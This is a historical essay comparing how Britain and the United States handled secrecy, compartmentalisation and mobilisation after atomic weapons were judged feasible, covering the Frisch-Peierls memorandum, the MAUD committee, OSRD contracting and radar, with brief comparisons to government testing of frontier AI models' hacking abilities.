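# How governments respond once a dangerous technology is judged feasible: secrecy, compartmentalisation and mobilisation

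## What governments decide when told that a dangerous technology can be built

Several times since the late 1930s, a small number of experts have told a government that a technology capable of great harm could probably be built. The government then had to decide whether to believe them, how much to spend, whom to tell and whom to put in charge, mostly before anyone could show that the experts were right. The atomic bomb is the case historians know best. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted one, which allows a comparison of how different states handled much the same news. The newest case is artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to work out which companies' AI systems would make dangerous tools for hackers.

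A government may have very little evidence when it decides. According to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), American officials approved the bomb project mainly on pen-and-paper calculations. Nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear reaction or proved that a factory could make the bomb's ingredients in useful amounts. President Franklin Roosevelt had approved the first uranium research in October 1939 on even less evidence. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), he did so because the United States could not risk Hitler's Germany being the only country with such bombs. This reasoning is sensible even for someone who thinks the experts are probably wrong, because a research committee costs little. The later decision to build a factory is harder.

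A minister who asks experts for a conservative estimate may get one that plays down the possibility of a dangerous technology or one that assumes the worst, and may not know which. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard later recalled, in a passage Ord quotes, that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while he himself thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where people who built AI took "conservative" to mean assuming that progress would not outrun expectations, and safety researchers took it to mean assuming that it would.

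The minister needs a feasibility finding, which is an expert judgment that people can build the technology, with a rough estimate of cost and time. The estimate matters as much as the judgment. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". This was an objection about cost, and answering it required figures. By Ord's figures, the American programme cost about 0.4 per cent of national income in its most expensive year.

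### Secrecy, compartmentalisation and mobilisation

Secrecy means keeping information, or a programme's existence, from outsiders. Compartmentalisation means dividing knowledge inside the programme so that each person learns only what their job requires. People often confuse the two, but the example of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows why the distinction matters.

During the war, Oak Ridge processed uranium for the American bomb. It had 75,000 inhabitants, which made it the fifth largest city in the state, but official maps left it out to keep it secret, as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Work inside the city was also compartmentalised. Mary Anne Bufard, who worked in a laundry, held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back for another wash if she heard clicking. Nobody told her what the clicks meant, and she learned that she had been checking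 for radiation only after the United States had used the bomb.

Secrecy hides a project from outsiders, and compartmentalisation limits what a leak can reveal. In 1943 *Business Week* ran an item about a laundry that washed uniforms for the Manhattan Project, which it described as probably the Army's most secret project. The damage was small, presumably because people who wash uniforms without knowing why have little to give away. At Los Alamos, the hidden laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bomb, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia, though elsewhere in the project workers learned only what they needed. According to the Nuclear Museum, he considered such exchanges essential for solving difficult problems.

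Governments put compartmentalisation into practice through the need-to-know rule, under which a clearance alone does not entitle a person to see any particular secret. In the American system, set out in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), people may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need that specific information for an authorised government task.

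Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. Under the same order, officials choose among Confidential, Secret and Top Secret by asking whether disclosure could reasonably cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Where the ordinary rules for a level seem too weak, a few senior officials can set up a special access programme with a deliberately short list of members. The order has limits that matter for any technology born outside government. It covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce, and it forbids officials to classify basic research with no clear bearing on national security. A company's discovery does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. (Nuclear weapons information has a law of its own, the Atomic Energy Act.)

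Mobilisation is the rapid redirection of money, people, materials and firms to one goal under government priority. A government can fund research for years without mobilising, as the United States did. By Ord's count, US spending on the project was then more than a hundred times higher in the last three years of the war than in the three years before. Mobilisation is also much of the reason that governments compartmentalise. A dozen physicists can keep a secret by not talking, but by June 1944 the American project employed a little over 125,000 people. Its managers needed them to build the plants but could not trust all of them with the project's purpose.

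### Five steps for comparing the cases

It helps to have a common outline when comparing states that differed so much. This one has five steps.

1. Warning: somebody with technical knowledge tells officials that the thing may be possible. The messenger often has no official standing, like Szilard, who in August 1939 got Albert Einstein to put his name to a letter to Roosevelt.
2. Expert assessment: specialists check the claim and put numbers on it. If it holds up, the result is a feasibility finding.
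3. Political commitment: somebody with power over budgets decides to build the thing, as opposed to studying it further.
4. Closure of information: scientists stop publishing, officials classify results, and managers restrict who inside the programme knows what.
5. Full-scale production: the programme moves from laboratories to plants, and the spending jumps.

In practice, governments skip some steps and reorder others. On 11 March 1942 Roosevelt sent a short note to Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads the note as the move from studying feasibility to building weapons. Roosevelt also demanded "absolute secrecy" in it, so commitment and secrecy came together. Some secrecy had begun much earlier, before the government had committed to anything large, when Szilard persuaded fellow physicists not to publish. German officials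 held a secret meeting on the subject in April 1939 and started a secret project straight afterwards, but production never followed. With AI, companies usually build the product first and the government assesses it afterwards.

### The physics of the bomb

Neutrons are uncharged particles found in the nuclei of atoms. When one strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this process, called fission, in December 1938. Each split also releases more neutrons, and if on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows exponentially in a chain reaction.

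A fission chain reaction grows very fast. If every fission causes two more, the eightieth doubling gives $2^{80}$ fissions, or about $10^{24}$. A kilogram of the right kind of uranium holds about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ atoms, so a reaction that starts with a single nucleus can split a large share of the kilogram in about eighty doublings.

The difficulty is getting the right kind of uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in weight. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by weight. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. It is the most expensive step in making a uranium bomb, and Ord puts it at about 60 per cent of the American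 bomb project's whole budget. One enrichment machine was the calutron, a vacuum chamber between two large magnets. The magnetic field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply than that of the heavier ones, so operators can collect them separately. Moore, in *The Calutron Girls*, counts 1,152 calutrons at a single Oak Ridge plant.

A bomb needs enough enriched uranium to reach critical mass, the smallest amount of a nuclear material that sustains an explosive chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so beyond a certain size enough neutrons stay inside to sustain the reaction. A casing that reflects neutrons back inward reduces the critical mass.

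The price of a bomb is roughly the amount of material multiplied by the cost of enriching each kilogram, so an error in the critical mass causes a proportional error in the estimated price. The early errors were enormous. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for a bare sphere, or 13 tons with a reflector. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, put the figure at "a pound or two", more than forty thousand times less than Perrin's 44 tons. Most of the drop came from considering nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, the kind that come directly from fission. (A bomb that relied on slowed neutrons would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted.) The new figure was too low, and so were the 5 kilograms that the two men suggested for a bomb in the memorandum that set off the British programme. The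 Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent, though Ord notes that less than half of that would have been critical in the same design. But even several times their estimate was light enough for an aircraft to carry, unlike 44 tons.

A second route avoids enrichment. A reactor is a controlled chain reaction, and it can run on natural uranium if the builders surround the uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons and so makes further fission more likely. Some of the uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium, which is far easier than separating isotopes. But a plutonium weapon is harder to design. With uranium-235, engineers can fire one piece into another down something like a gun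 barrel. Plutonium from a reactor contains impurities that start the reaction too early for that method, so the designers had to use explosives to crush a ball of it inward, a technique called implosion.

Ord observes that every country that considered a plutonium bomb had the idea before it had isolated any plutonium. The physicists predicted from theory how plutonium would behave.

### What is different about AI

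Nobody can do this for an AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it using software that processes an enormous quantity of text, other data and practice tasks, and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's output. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who copies them can use the model if they have the computers to run it.

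The ability to break into computers may or may not develop during a model's training, along with many other abilities. Engineers do not program it in, and so far nobody can reliably detect it by reading the model's weights. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they have no dependable formula for predicting a particular skill from that error. So they give the trained model tasks and score the results, which sometimes change the company's plans. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in hacking ability.

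Tests of an AI model are better evidence of what it can do than of what it can't. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had poor instructions or too few tools, and somebody else may supply better ones next month. A government can predict within fairly tight limits what a given mass of uranium will do, but for a model it has only a record of what the model has done so far.

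American policy on AI now relies on testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, lead work on a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that qualifies is classed as a covered frontier model. The order also asks companies to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Companies can decline that request, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they may not be told the result. The government is now assessing technology that already exists and belongs to private firms, whereas officials in 1940 were asking whether anyone could build an atomic bomb at all.

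### Feasibility as a secret

If a government does conclude that a dangerous technology will work, that conclusion is worth hiding, even from a rival who already knows all the science. Ord counts the bare fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the most important secrets of the war. He compares the position of a government in doubt to an all-pay auction, in which the losers pay their bids too. The government commits some amount of money. If the amount is too small, it loses the money and gets no weapon. (The comparison is a bit loose, since the bid to beat is an unknown cost and not another bidder's offer.)

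Learning that a weapon can be built can change whether a government should try to build it. Let $V$ be the value of the weapon to the government, $B$ the cost of the programme and $p$ the government's estimate of the chance that $B$ will be enough. The expected gain is $pV - B$, so the programme is worth starting only if $p > B/V$. Suppose the weapon is worth ten times what the programme costs. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent should stay out, since on average it would lose half of what it spent. If a rival then explodes a bomb, the government's estimate of $p$ jumps towards 1 even though it has obtained no blueprints, and the same programme now promises a gain of up to nine times its cost.

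An article from the International Atomic Energy Agency treats Hiroshima in roughly this way. The basic principles, including those of every separation process later used, were already known around the world, but people did not know whether they could produce a weapon of practical military value. The article calls the answer "the great disclosure". The Soviet Union expanded its own programme immediately afterwards, which Ord takes as confirmation. It probably is, in part. But Hiroshima also showed Stalin what the weapon could do and who had it, which would have raised $V$ as well as $p$, and we can't tell from the speed of the Soviet reaction how much each contributed. A rival's success proves only that the technology is possible with the rival's budget, factories and scientists, so it does not put $p$ at 1 for everyone.

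It is also easy to lose the secret that a dangerous technology can be built. For the atomic bomb, that secret lasted, at least officially, until the first use in war. A company that sells access to a frontier AI model, or publishes its test scores, shows every competitor and foreign government on the same day that spending on that scale produces that capability. The NSA can classify its own measurements, but that hides little about a model that anyone with an account can test.

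## Britain, 1940 to 1943: from a six-page memorandum to a secret programme

At the start of 1940 hardly anyone in the British government expected an atomic bomb. Several universities had begun research on uranium the year before, but the early results were discouraging. In *The British Mission*, the British defence scientist Dennis Fakley recounts that officials moved people and money to more promising defence work once the war began. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. Before the end of 1941, Britain became the first country to approve an atomic weapons programme.

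The estimate that changed officials' minds came from Otto Frisch, a refugee from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany, who both worked at the University of Birmingham. The physics department there was working on radar, but Britain classed the two men as enemy aliens and barred them from secret radar work. According to the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, officials let them work on nuclear physics because they thought it less sensitive.

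### The calculation

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls asked in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* how much nearly pure uranium-235 was needed for an explosion. They argued from simple theory that almost every neutron that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it, whatever the neutron's speed. The amount needed, called the critical mass, then depended mainly on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus.

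The average distance is called the mean free path, $\lambda = 1/(n\sigma)$, where $n$ is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and $\sigma$ is the cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured the cross-section of pure uranium-235 for fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls assumed $10^{-23}$ square centimetres, or 10 barns. For uranium metal with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, that gives a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres. They also assumed each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, which put the critical radius at 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 centimetres. A ball of that radius is about the size of a golf ball and would weigh 600 grams.

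Mark Chadwick's figures give a critical mass of 46 kilograms for a bare ball, so the estimate was about 77 times too low. The main mistake was the cross-section, which is about 1.2 barns. The critical radius varies as $1/\sigma$ and the mass as the cube of the radius, so overestimating the cross-section about eight times makes the mass nearly 600 times too low. The two men also ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it. Scattering delays a neutron's escape and reduces the amount of uranium needed, so leaving it out cancelled much of the first error.

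Physicists still disagree about how excusable the 10-barn figure was. According to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), it was twenty times the value known in 1940. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the choice was not unreasonable at the time, and *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" even though the critical mass was far too low. But if Frisch and Peierls had put the known value into the same formula, they would have got a critical mass $20^3$, or 8,000, times larger, which is nearly 5 tonnes. That is about a hundred times too high, an error roughly as large as the one they made, but in the opposite direction. It might well have persuaded them to drop the subject, and the government would probably never have heard from them.

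Frisch and Peierls also estimated the energy of the explosion. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) traces the first documented formula for a bomb's energy to their memorandum. The memorandum's worked example, a 4.7-kilogram ball, gives about 10,000 tons of TNT. This is close to the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, although a real ball of that size would not have exploded.

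### Advice to the government

Frisch and Peierls wrote part of the memorandum for officials without scientific training, and included advice on secrecy. The basic facts about fission were already in the journals, so they asked the government to hide the connection between separating uranium isotopes and making a bomb. They warned that any rumour of this connection "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

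Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb project, and thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had had the idea. They still wanted Britain to start production as soon as possible. They argued that no shelter could protect large numbers of people, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once there was proof of a German bomb. This reasoning, set out more than five years before the first nuclear test, is the argument for nuclear deterrence. It holds even if a German bomb is fairly unlikely, provided that Britain can afford its own. Their case was weaker on cost, because they admitted that they lacked the experience to cost a large chemical plant but still called the cost "certainly not prohibitive".

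Frisch and Peierls also suggested that British intelligence could find out what Germany was doing by watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes.

Frisch and Peierls warned that wind would spread the radioactive material, so Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing a great many civilians. This, they wrote, "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". The historian Sabine Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, reads this as essentially ruling out ever using the bomb. That seems too strong, given the "may", but it was a real objection. It does not appear in the main text of the official report of 1941, which counted the effect on enemy morale among the bomb's advantages.

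### The committee and the enemy aliens

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to their head of department, Mark Oliphant. He sent it to Tizard, who passed it to George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London. Thomson's committee first met on 10 April 1940, within weeks of the memorandum. Tizard remained unconvinced and told the War Cabinet that anything of real military significance was very unlikely.

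The committee soon took its name, MAUD, from a telegram that Niels Bohr had sent from Denmark, which ended with a message for "Maud Ray Kent". Maud Ray, who lived in Kent, had been governess to Bohr's children, but British physicists took the words for a code. One of them worked out that they were nearly an anagram of "radium taken".

Security rules kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee assessing their own idea, though nobody in Britain knew it better. In September 1940 officials compromised by setting up a technical subcommittee on which both men could sit. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, which oversaw the work, could not employ enemy aliens, so it paid universities, which could. Most of the Oxford team came from abroad.

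So Britain entrusted the most important secret of the war to people it had barred from lesser ones. This happened because officials base security rules on how sensitive they already believe a subject to be, and in 1939 they did not believe an atomic bomb was feasible. If they had guarded nuclear physics as closely as radar, Frisch and Peierls could not have worked on it, and the warning might have come much later.

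### How MAUD checked the idea

The committee divided the work among four universities (Birmingham, Liverpool, Oxford and Cambridge) and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). The investigation was cheap. The universities paid for the research themselves until September 1940, and the ministry's first contracts with all four totalled £7,500.

At Liverpool, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that the assumed cross-section was much too large. He remembered an American measurement that implied a value of only about 0.4 barns. He thought this was probably too small, because it was well below the physical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. He therefore began measuring the cross-section with Liverpool's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and Frisch joined him. This was a sensible way to assess the feasibility claim, because the conclusion depended most on that number. By 1941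 American measurements on a minute sample of pure uranium-235 had raised the estimate of the critical mass from 600 grams to about 8 kilograms, which was far more accurate but still much too low.

Oxford worked on enrichment under Francis Simon, another refugee from Germany. Simon favoured gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238, and average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the weight. A single pass therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most $\sqrt{352/349} - 1$, or 0.43 per cent. Getting from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 takes more than 1,600 successive passes, which is why the plant had to be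 so large.

In July 1941, after fifteen months, the committee produced two reports, one on uranium as a source of power and the other on the bomb. In the bomb report, the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a uranium bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. They recommended giving the work the highest priority and collaborating more closely with the United States. They also argued that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon.

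### The estimates against the outcome

Ord compared the committee's figures with what the American programme later achieved.

| | MAUD estimate, July 1941 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material per bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 | 64 kg of uranium, enriched to 80 per cent | 5 to 6 times too low |
| Energy released | about 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons | about 4 times too low |
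| Cost of plant | £5 million ($20 million) | at least $870 million | more than 40 times too low |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | $97 million | about 70 times too low |
| Material for the first bomb | end of 1943 | summer 1945 | about a year and a half late |

(The committee itself gave the explosion as equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT in destructive effect. The figure in the table is Ord's, for the total energy.)

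The committee's estimates of material and energy were good enough for planning, but its cost estimates were badly wrong. Ord's figure for running costs may even understate the error, because he takes the plant's output as ten bombs a year, while the committee expected three a month.

The comparison of plant costs is reasonably fair because the planned and actual outputs were similar. The committee planned for a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. By the end of the war the American plants were making enough for a Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, or a little over 0.8 kilograms a day. Some of the extra cost came from haste, since the United States paid for several enrichment methods at once. But the gaseous diffusion plant alone, which used the method the committee had recommended, took about a quarter of a budget of $1.83 billion, more than twenty times the committee's estimate.

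In October 1941 James Chadwick told American visitors that if pure uranium-235 could be made available, there was a 99 per cent chance of producing an explosion. He was right to be confident, but most of the money went on obtaining the pure uranium-235. Although the committee could check the cross-section in a university laboratory, it had no way to check the price of a factory unlike any that existed, and its members acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. They sensibly proposed delaying the very large spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant.

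The committee was also wrong about some of the alternatives. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, it dismissed plutonium, the centrifuge and the electromagnetic method. In the American programme, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

Experts who are right that something will work can therefore still badly misjudge its cost. The estimates that reach ministers are also likely to be too low, because scientists who conclude that a weapon is impractical seldom approach the government, which hears disproportionately from those whose errors made it look easy. Perrin published his estimate of 44 tons in a journal, whereas Frisch and Peierls took their estimate of 600 grams to the government. Fifteen months of checking removed much of this bias from the physics but very little from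 the cost estimate. Had British ministers known the true cost, well over £200 million, it's hard to believe they would have considered building the plant themselves.

### Churchill's decision and Tube Alloys

Winston Churchill approved the programme on 30 August 1941, before the official advice reached him. The reports were still on their way through the Ministry of Aircraft Production, a scientific advisory committee and the chiefs of staff. Fakley attributes the early decision to a great deal of unofficial lobbying. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had followed the committee's technical meetings closely and took the matter straight to him. Churchill was "quite content with the existing explosives", in words that Lee quotes, but felt that he should not "stand in the path of improvement". The panel of scientists reviewing the reports finished more than three weeks later, by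 which time its conclusions could affect how Britain went about the project but hardly whether it did. (A summary of the committee's findings also reached Moscow that September.)

Churchill decided quickly, before the official review had finished, and this worked because Cherwell was right. If Cherwell had been wrong, the review would not have protected Churchill from acting on bad advice.

To run the programme, the government set up a directorate called Tube Alloys inside the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. Officials chose the misleading name because it suggested a dull branch of metallurgy that a country at war might plausibly need. Wallace Akers, an ICI executive, directed the technical work, and Sir John Anderson, a senior minister, supervised policy.

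### Losing and regaining the American partnership

Britain could do the research but could not realistically build the plants. The MAUD Committee had warned that construction would need the same highly skilled workers who made turbines, and British industry was already short of them. German bombers could also reach any site in the country. The committee had discussed moving the main development work to America. Oliphant, who pressed its findings on American scientists during a visit in the summer of 1941, thought all the industrial work should go there.

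In October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and then said only that he and his advisers were considering it. Britain was ahead at the time, and he had long been reluctant to share scientific secrets without a definite return. Lee counts this response among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the United States.

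Within months the Americans had overtaken the British. By the middle of 1942 Anderson was warning that British knowledge was fast losing its value as a bargaining counter. That June Churchill proposed to Roosevelt that they pool everything and work as equals, and he came away with great faith in the president's willingness to cooperate. The officials who ran the American project did not share that willingness. When Anderson sent written proposals in August, the US Army was taking over the work, and its security rules soon limited the exchange of information to little more than gaseous diffusion and heavy water. Early in 1943 an American memorandum in effect applied the need-to-know rule to allies, limiting the British and Canadians to areas where their help would benefit the project.

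Lee may be too hard on Churchill. A warm reply in 1941 might have secured better terms, but Roosevelt's assurances in June 1942 did not stop his own officials from shutting Britain out a few months later. An exchange of letters may not have bound them any better. Britain's main asset was its knowledge of how to make a bomb, and it had already given the Americans the MAUD reports. The Americans next needed factories, which Britain could not supply.

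The British then considered a wholly independent programme but concluded that it could not produce results in time to influence the war in Europe, so they had to negotiate with the Americans. Vannevar Bush and Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, met Churchill in London in July 1943. Fakley writes that they cleared up most of the misunderstandings at that meeting, but Lee thinks that it failed and that Churchill had to settle the matter with Roosevelt in person.

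Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against third parties or giving them information about it. They would resume exchanging information, and a joint committee would oversee the collaboration. In return, Britain gave up any claim to post-war commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. Lee adds that Churchill accepted American command of the Normandy landings as part of the bargain.

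When the exchange resumed, the scale of the American project staggered the British. Its estimated total cost already exceeded $1 billion, while Britain spent about half a million pounds on its own project in all of 1943. James Chadwick decided that Britain should abandon the idea of a wartime project at home and send its scientists to America. About 35 joined the electromagnetic enrichment team at Berkeley, California, and 19 went to Los Alamos. The Americans placed them in existing groups, though not in those preparing plutonium or studying its chemistry and metallurgy.

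Frisch and Peierls both went to Los Alamos and led research groups there. Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate the critical mass of uranium-235 by experiment, about five years after he had miscalculated it in Birmingham.

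## Radar and the American research office, 1940 to 1945: mobilising science through contracts

When Mark Oliphant took the MAUD Committee's findings to America in the summer of 1941, the United States already had an organisation that could turn such findings into research programmes. The organisation was about a year old and spent far more on radar and rockets than on atomic fission.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, was largely responsible for the organisation's creation. After war broke out in Europe, he became convinced that the United States would enter it and that American weapons research was badly behind. With the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the head of Bell Laboratories, he proposed a committee of scientists to work on military problems. According to *The Manhattan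 Project*, an online history, Bush cleared the plan with the armed forces and won the support of Roosevelt's closest adviser, Harry Hopkins, before meeting the president on 12 June 1940. France was about to fall, and Roosevelt agreed in less than ten minutes.

Roosevelt could decide so quickly partly because he was paying experts to find out which weapons were worth pursuing, and did not have to believe in any particular one himself. That was a much easier decision than the one Churchill faced over the bomb a year later. Roosevelt also paid for the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) out of his own discretionary funds, so he did not need to persuade Congress first.

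Six of the committee's eight members were civilians, and the Army and Navy had one seat each. At their first meeting, on 2 July, they decided to pay universities and firms to do the research instead of building government laboratories. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this a radical move, because the federal government then paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. Bush promised the armed services that the committee would supplement their research, not replace it. The Naval Research Laboratory still treated it as a competitor, and Bush bypassed the laboratory by winning the support of other naval offices. He was also stricter than the British about foreigners, barring foreign-born scientists from committee membership a few months before Britain found a way to seat Frisch and Peierls on a subcommittee.

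The NDRC could show that a device worked but then had to hand it to the military for development, and it had no responsibility for medicine. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941) dealt with both problems by creating the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with the NDRC as its weapons branch and a new committee for medical research. The order put a single director under the president's direct supervision and let him sign contracts with universities, firms and individuals. Bush became director and could now use the prestige of the White House in dealing with other agencies, though Gross and Sampat note that he did so sparingly. Congress now voted the office's funding. OSRD's staff never exceeded about 1,500, because nearly all the researchers worked for other employers.

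### How the contracts worked

Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's specialist sections, the armed services and Allied governments. A section turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. In urgent cases he could approve a project immediately. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

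To find contractors, the committee surveyed the country's universities in the summer of 1940 and listed their laboratories, staff and current research. It favoured institutions that could start with the fewest new people and buildings. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a certain date, but the government did not dictate the method. Contracts often ran for only six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract.

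OSRD reimbursed the direct cost of research. It also paid towards overheads, which was new at the time, covering things such as buildings and administration. The overhead rates were generous, at 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms.

Patents caused more trouble. The NDRC's first contracts let the government alone decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often in fields where they had already spent years of their own money, and the government could have licensed the results to a competitor. After long negotiations, the NDRC introduced the long-form clause, which gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent free licence to use it for national defence. The NDRC had wanted a licence for all government purposes but failed to get it. It kept the original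 short-form clause, under which the government normally took ownership, for medical research and for large university laboratories that the government had equipped. It also moved the fission contracts to the short form once a bomb looked likely.

The government gave up some of its claim on inventions to get companies working quickly. That seems a sensible trade in 1940, when the companies had the engineers and the government had almost none to spare.

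OSRD spent more than $536 million in total, less than a third of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat count over 2,500 contracts. In a separate study of the archives, *America, Jump-started* (2020), they found records of 2,254, with 461 contractors. The money was highly concentrated. MIT received 23 per cent, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) 17 per cent and Harvard 6 per cent, while the ten largest industrial contractors together received 12.5 per cent.

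All three of those universities had a senior figure among OSRD's leaders. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia complained during the war that the money was going to big business and a handful of elite institutions. Bush's colleagues had expected this criticism and thought speed mattered more. They may have been right about speed, but the choice had lasting effects. Gross and Sampat compared patenting before and after the war across combinations of county and technology. By 1970, those with the largest share of OSRD-funded patents were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with none, although the two groups had followed similar trends before 1940. Some of that gap could come from inventors moving between places, so it doesn't measure how much extra invention the country got.

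### The magnetron

A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so the echo from an aircraft 150 kilometres away comes back after a thousandth of a second. Finding the aircraft's direction requires a narrow beam, and the width of a beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, a beam 6 degrees wide needs an antenna about 15 metres across, which is too large for a fighter, but at 10 centimetres it needs a dish only about one metre across.

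British, German and American engineers understood the advantage of these short waves, called microwaves, but none could generate enough power. In the summer of 1940 an NDRC committee under Alfred Loomis, a rich lawyer with a private physics laboratory, looked for a powerful enough source in the United States but found none. The best American device produced about one watt at 10 centimetres.

Two physicists in Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, had solved the problem that February, in the department where Frisch and Peierls were excluded from radar work. Their cavity magnetron was a copper block with several hollow chambers around a central space. A magnet made electrons circle past the chambers' openings, which set up strong electrical oscillations in them, a little like the way blowing across a bottle makes the air inside hum. When Bell Laboratories tested one that autumn, it produced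 about 15 kilowatts.

Henry Tizard, who had been sceptical about the bomb, led the mission that brought the magnetron to Washington in September 1940. His team had permission to reveal any British military secret in exchange for American ones. The US Army and Navy did not let the NDRC talk to the visitors until the middle of the month, and neither service expected to learn much about radar. When the two sides compared their older, long-wave equipment, they found that a British set and an American one were almost the same and used the same frequency. Each country had developed its set in secret and paid the full cost.

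Britain benefited from this exchange. The Americans put a radar for British night fighters at the top of their project list, and the two countries kept sharing radar research until the end of the war. By contrast, Churchill hesitated to collaborate on the bomb in 1941, and about a year later the United States shut Britain out. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had more to gain from keeping the bomb to itself, but the radar case suggests that an ally with a short-lived technical lead and too few factories should share early.

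### The Radiation Laboratory

Loomis's committee wanted one central laboratory. It chose MIT because a few scientists there already knew about microwaves, others would be willing to come, and the sea and Boston's airport were close enough for tests. Work began on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists, several months before MIT and the NDRC finished negotiating the contract.

A conference on nuclear physics at MIT that autumn made the recruiting easy to hide. By its end, the organisers had signed up the core of the staff in private meetings. They called the place the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it did nuclear physics. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, its successor, people considered that subject too immature to affect the war. The NDRC was also paying for uranium research at the time, so the cover story for radar accidentally hinted at another secret, which turned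 out to be bigger.

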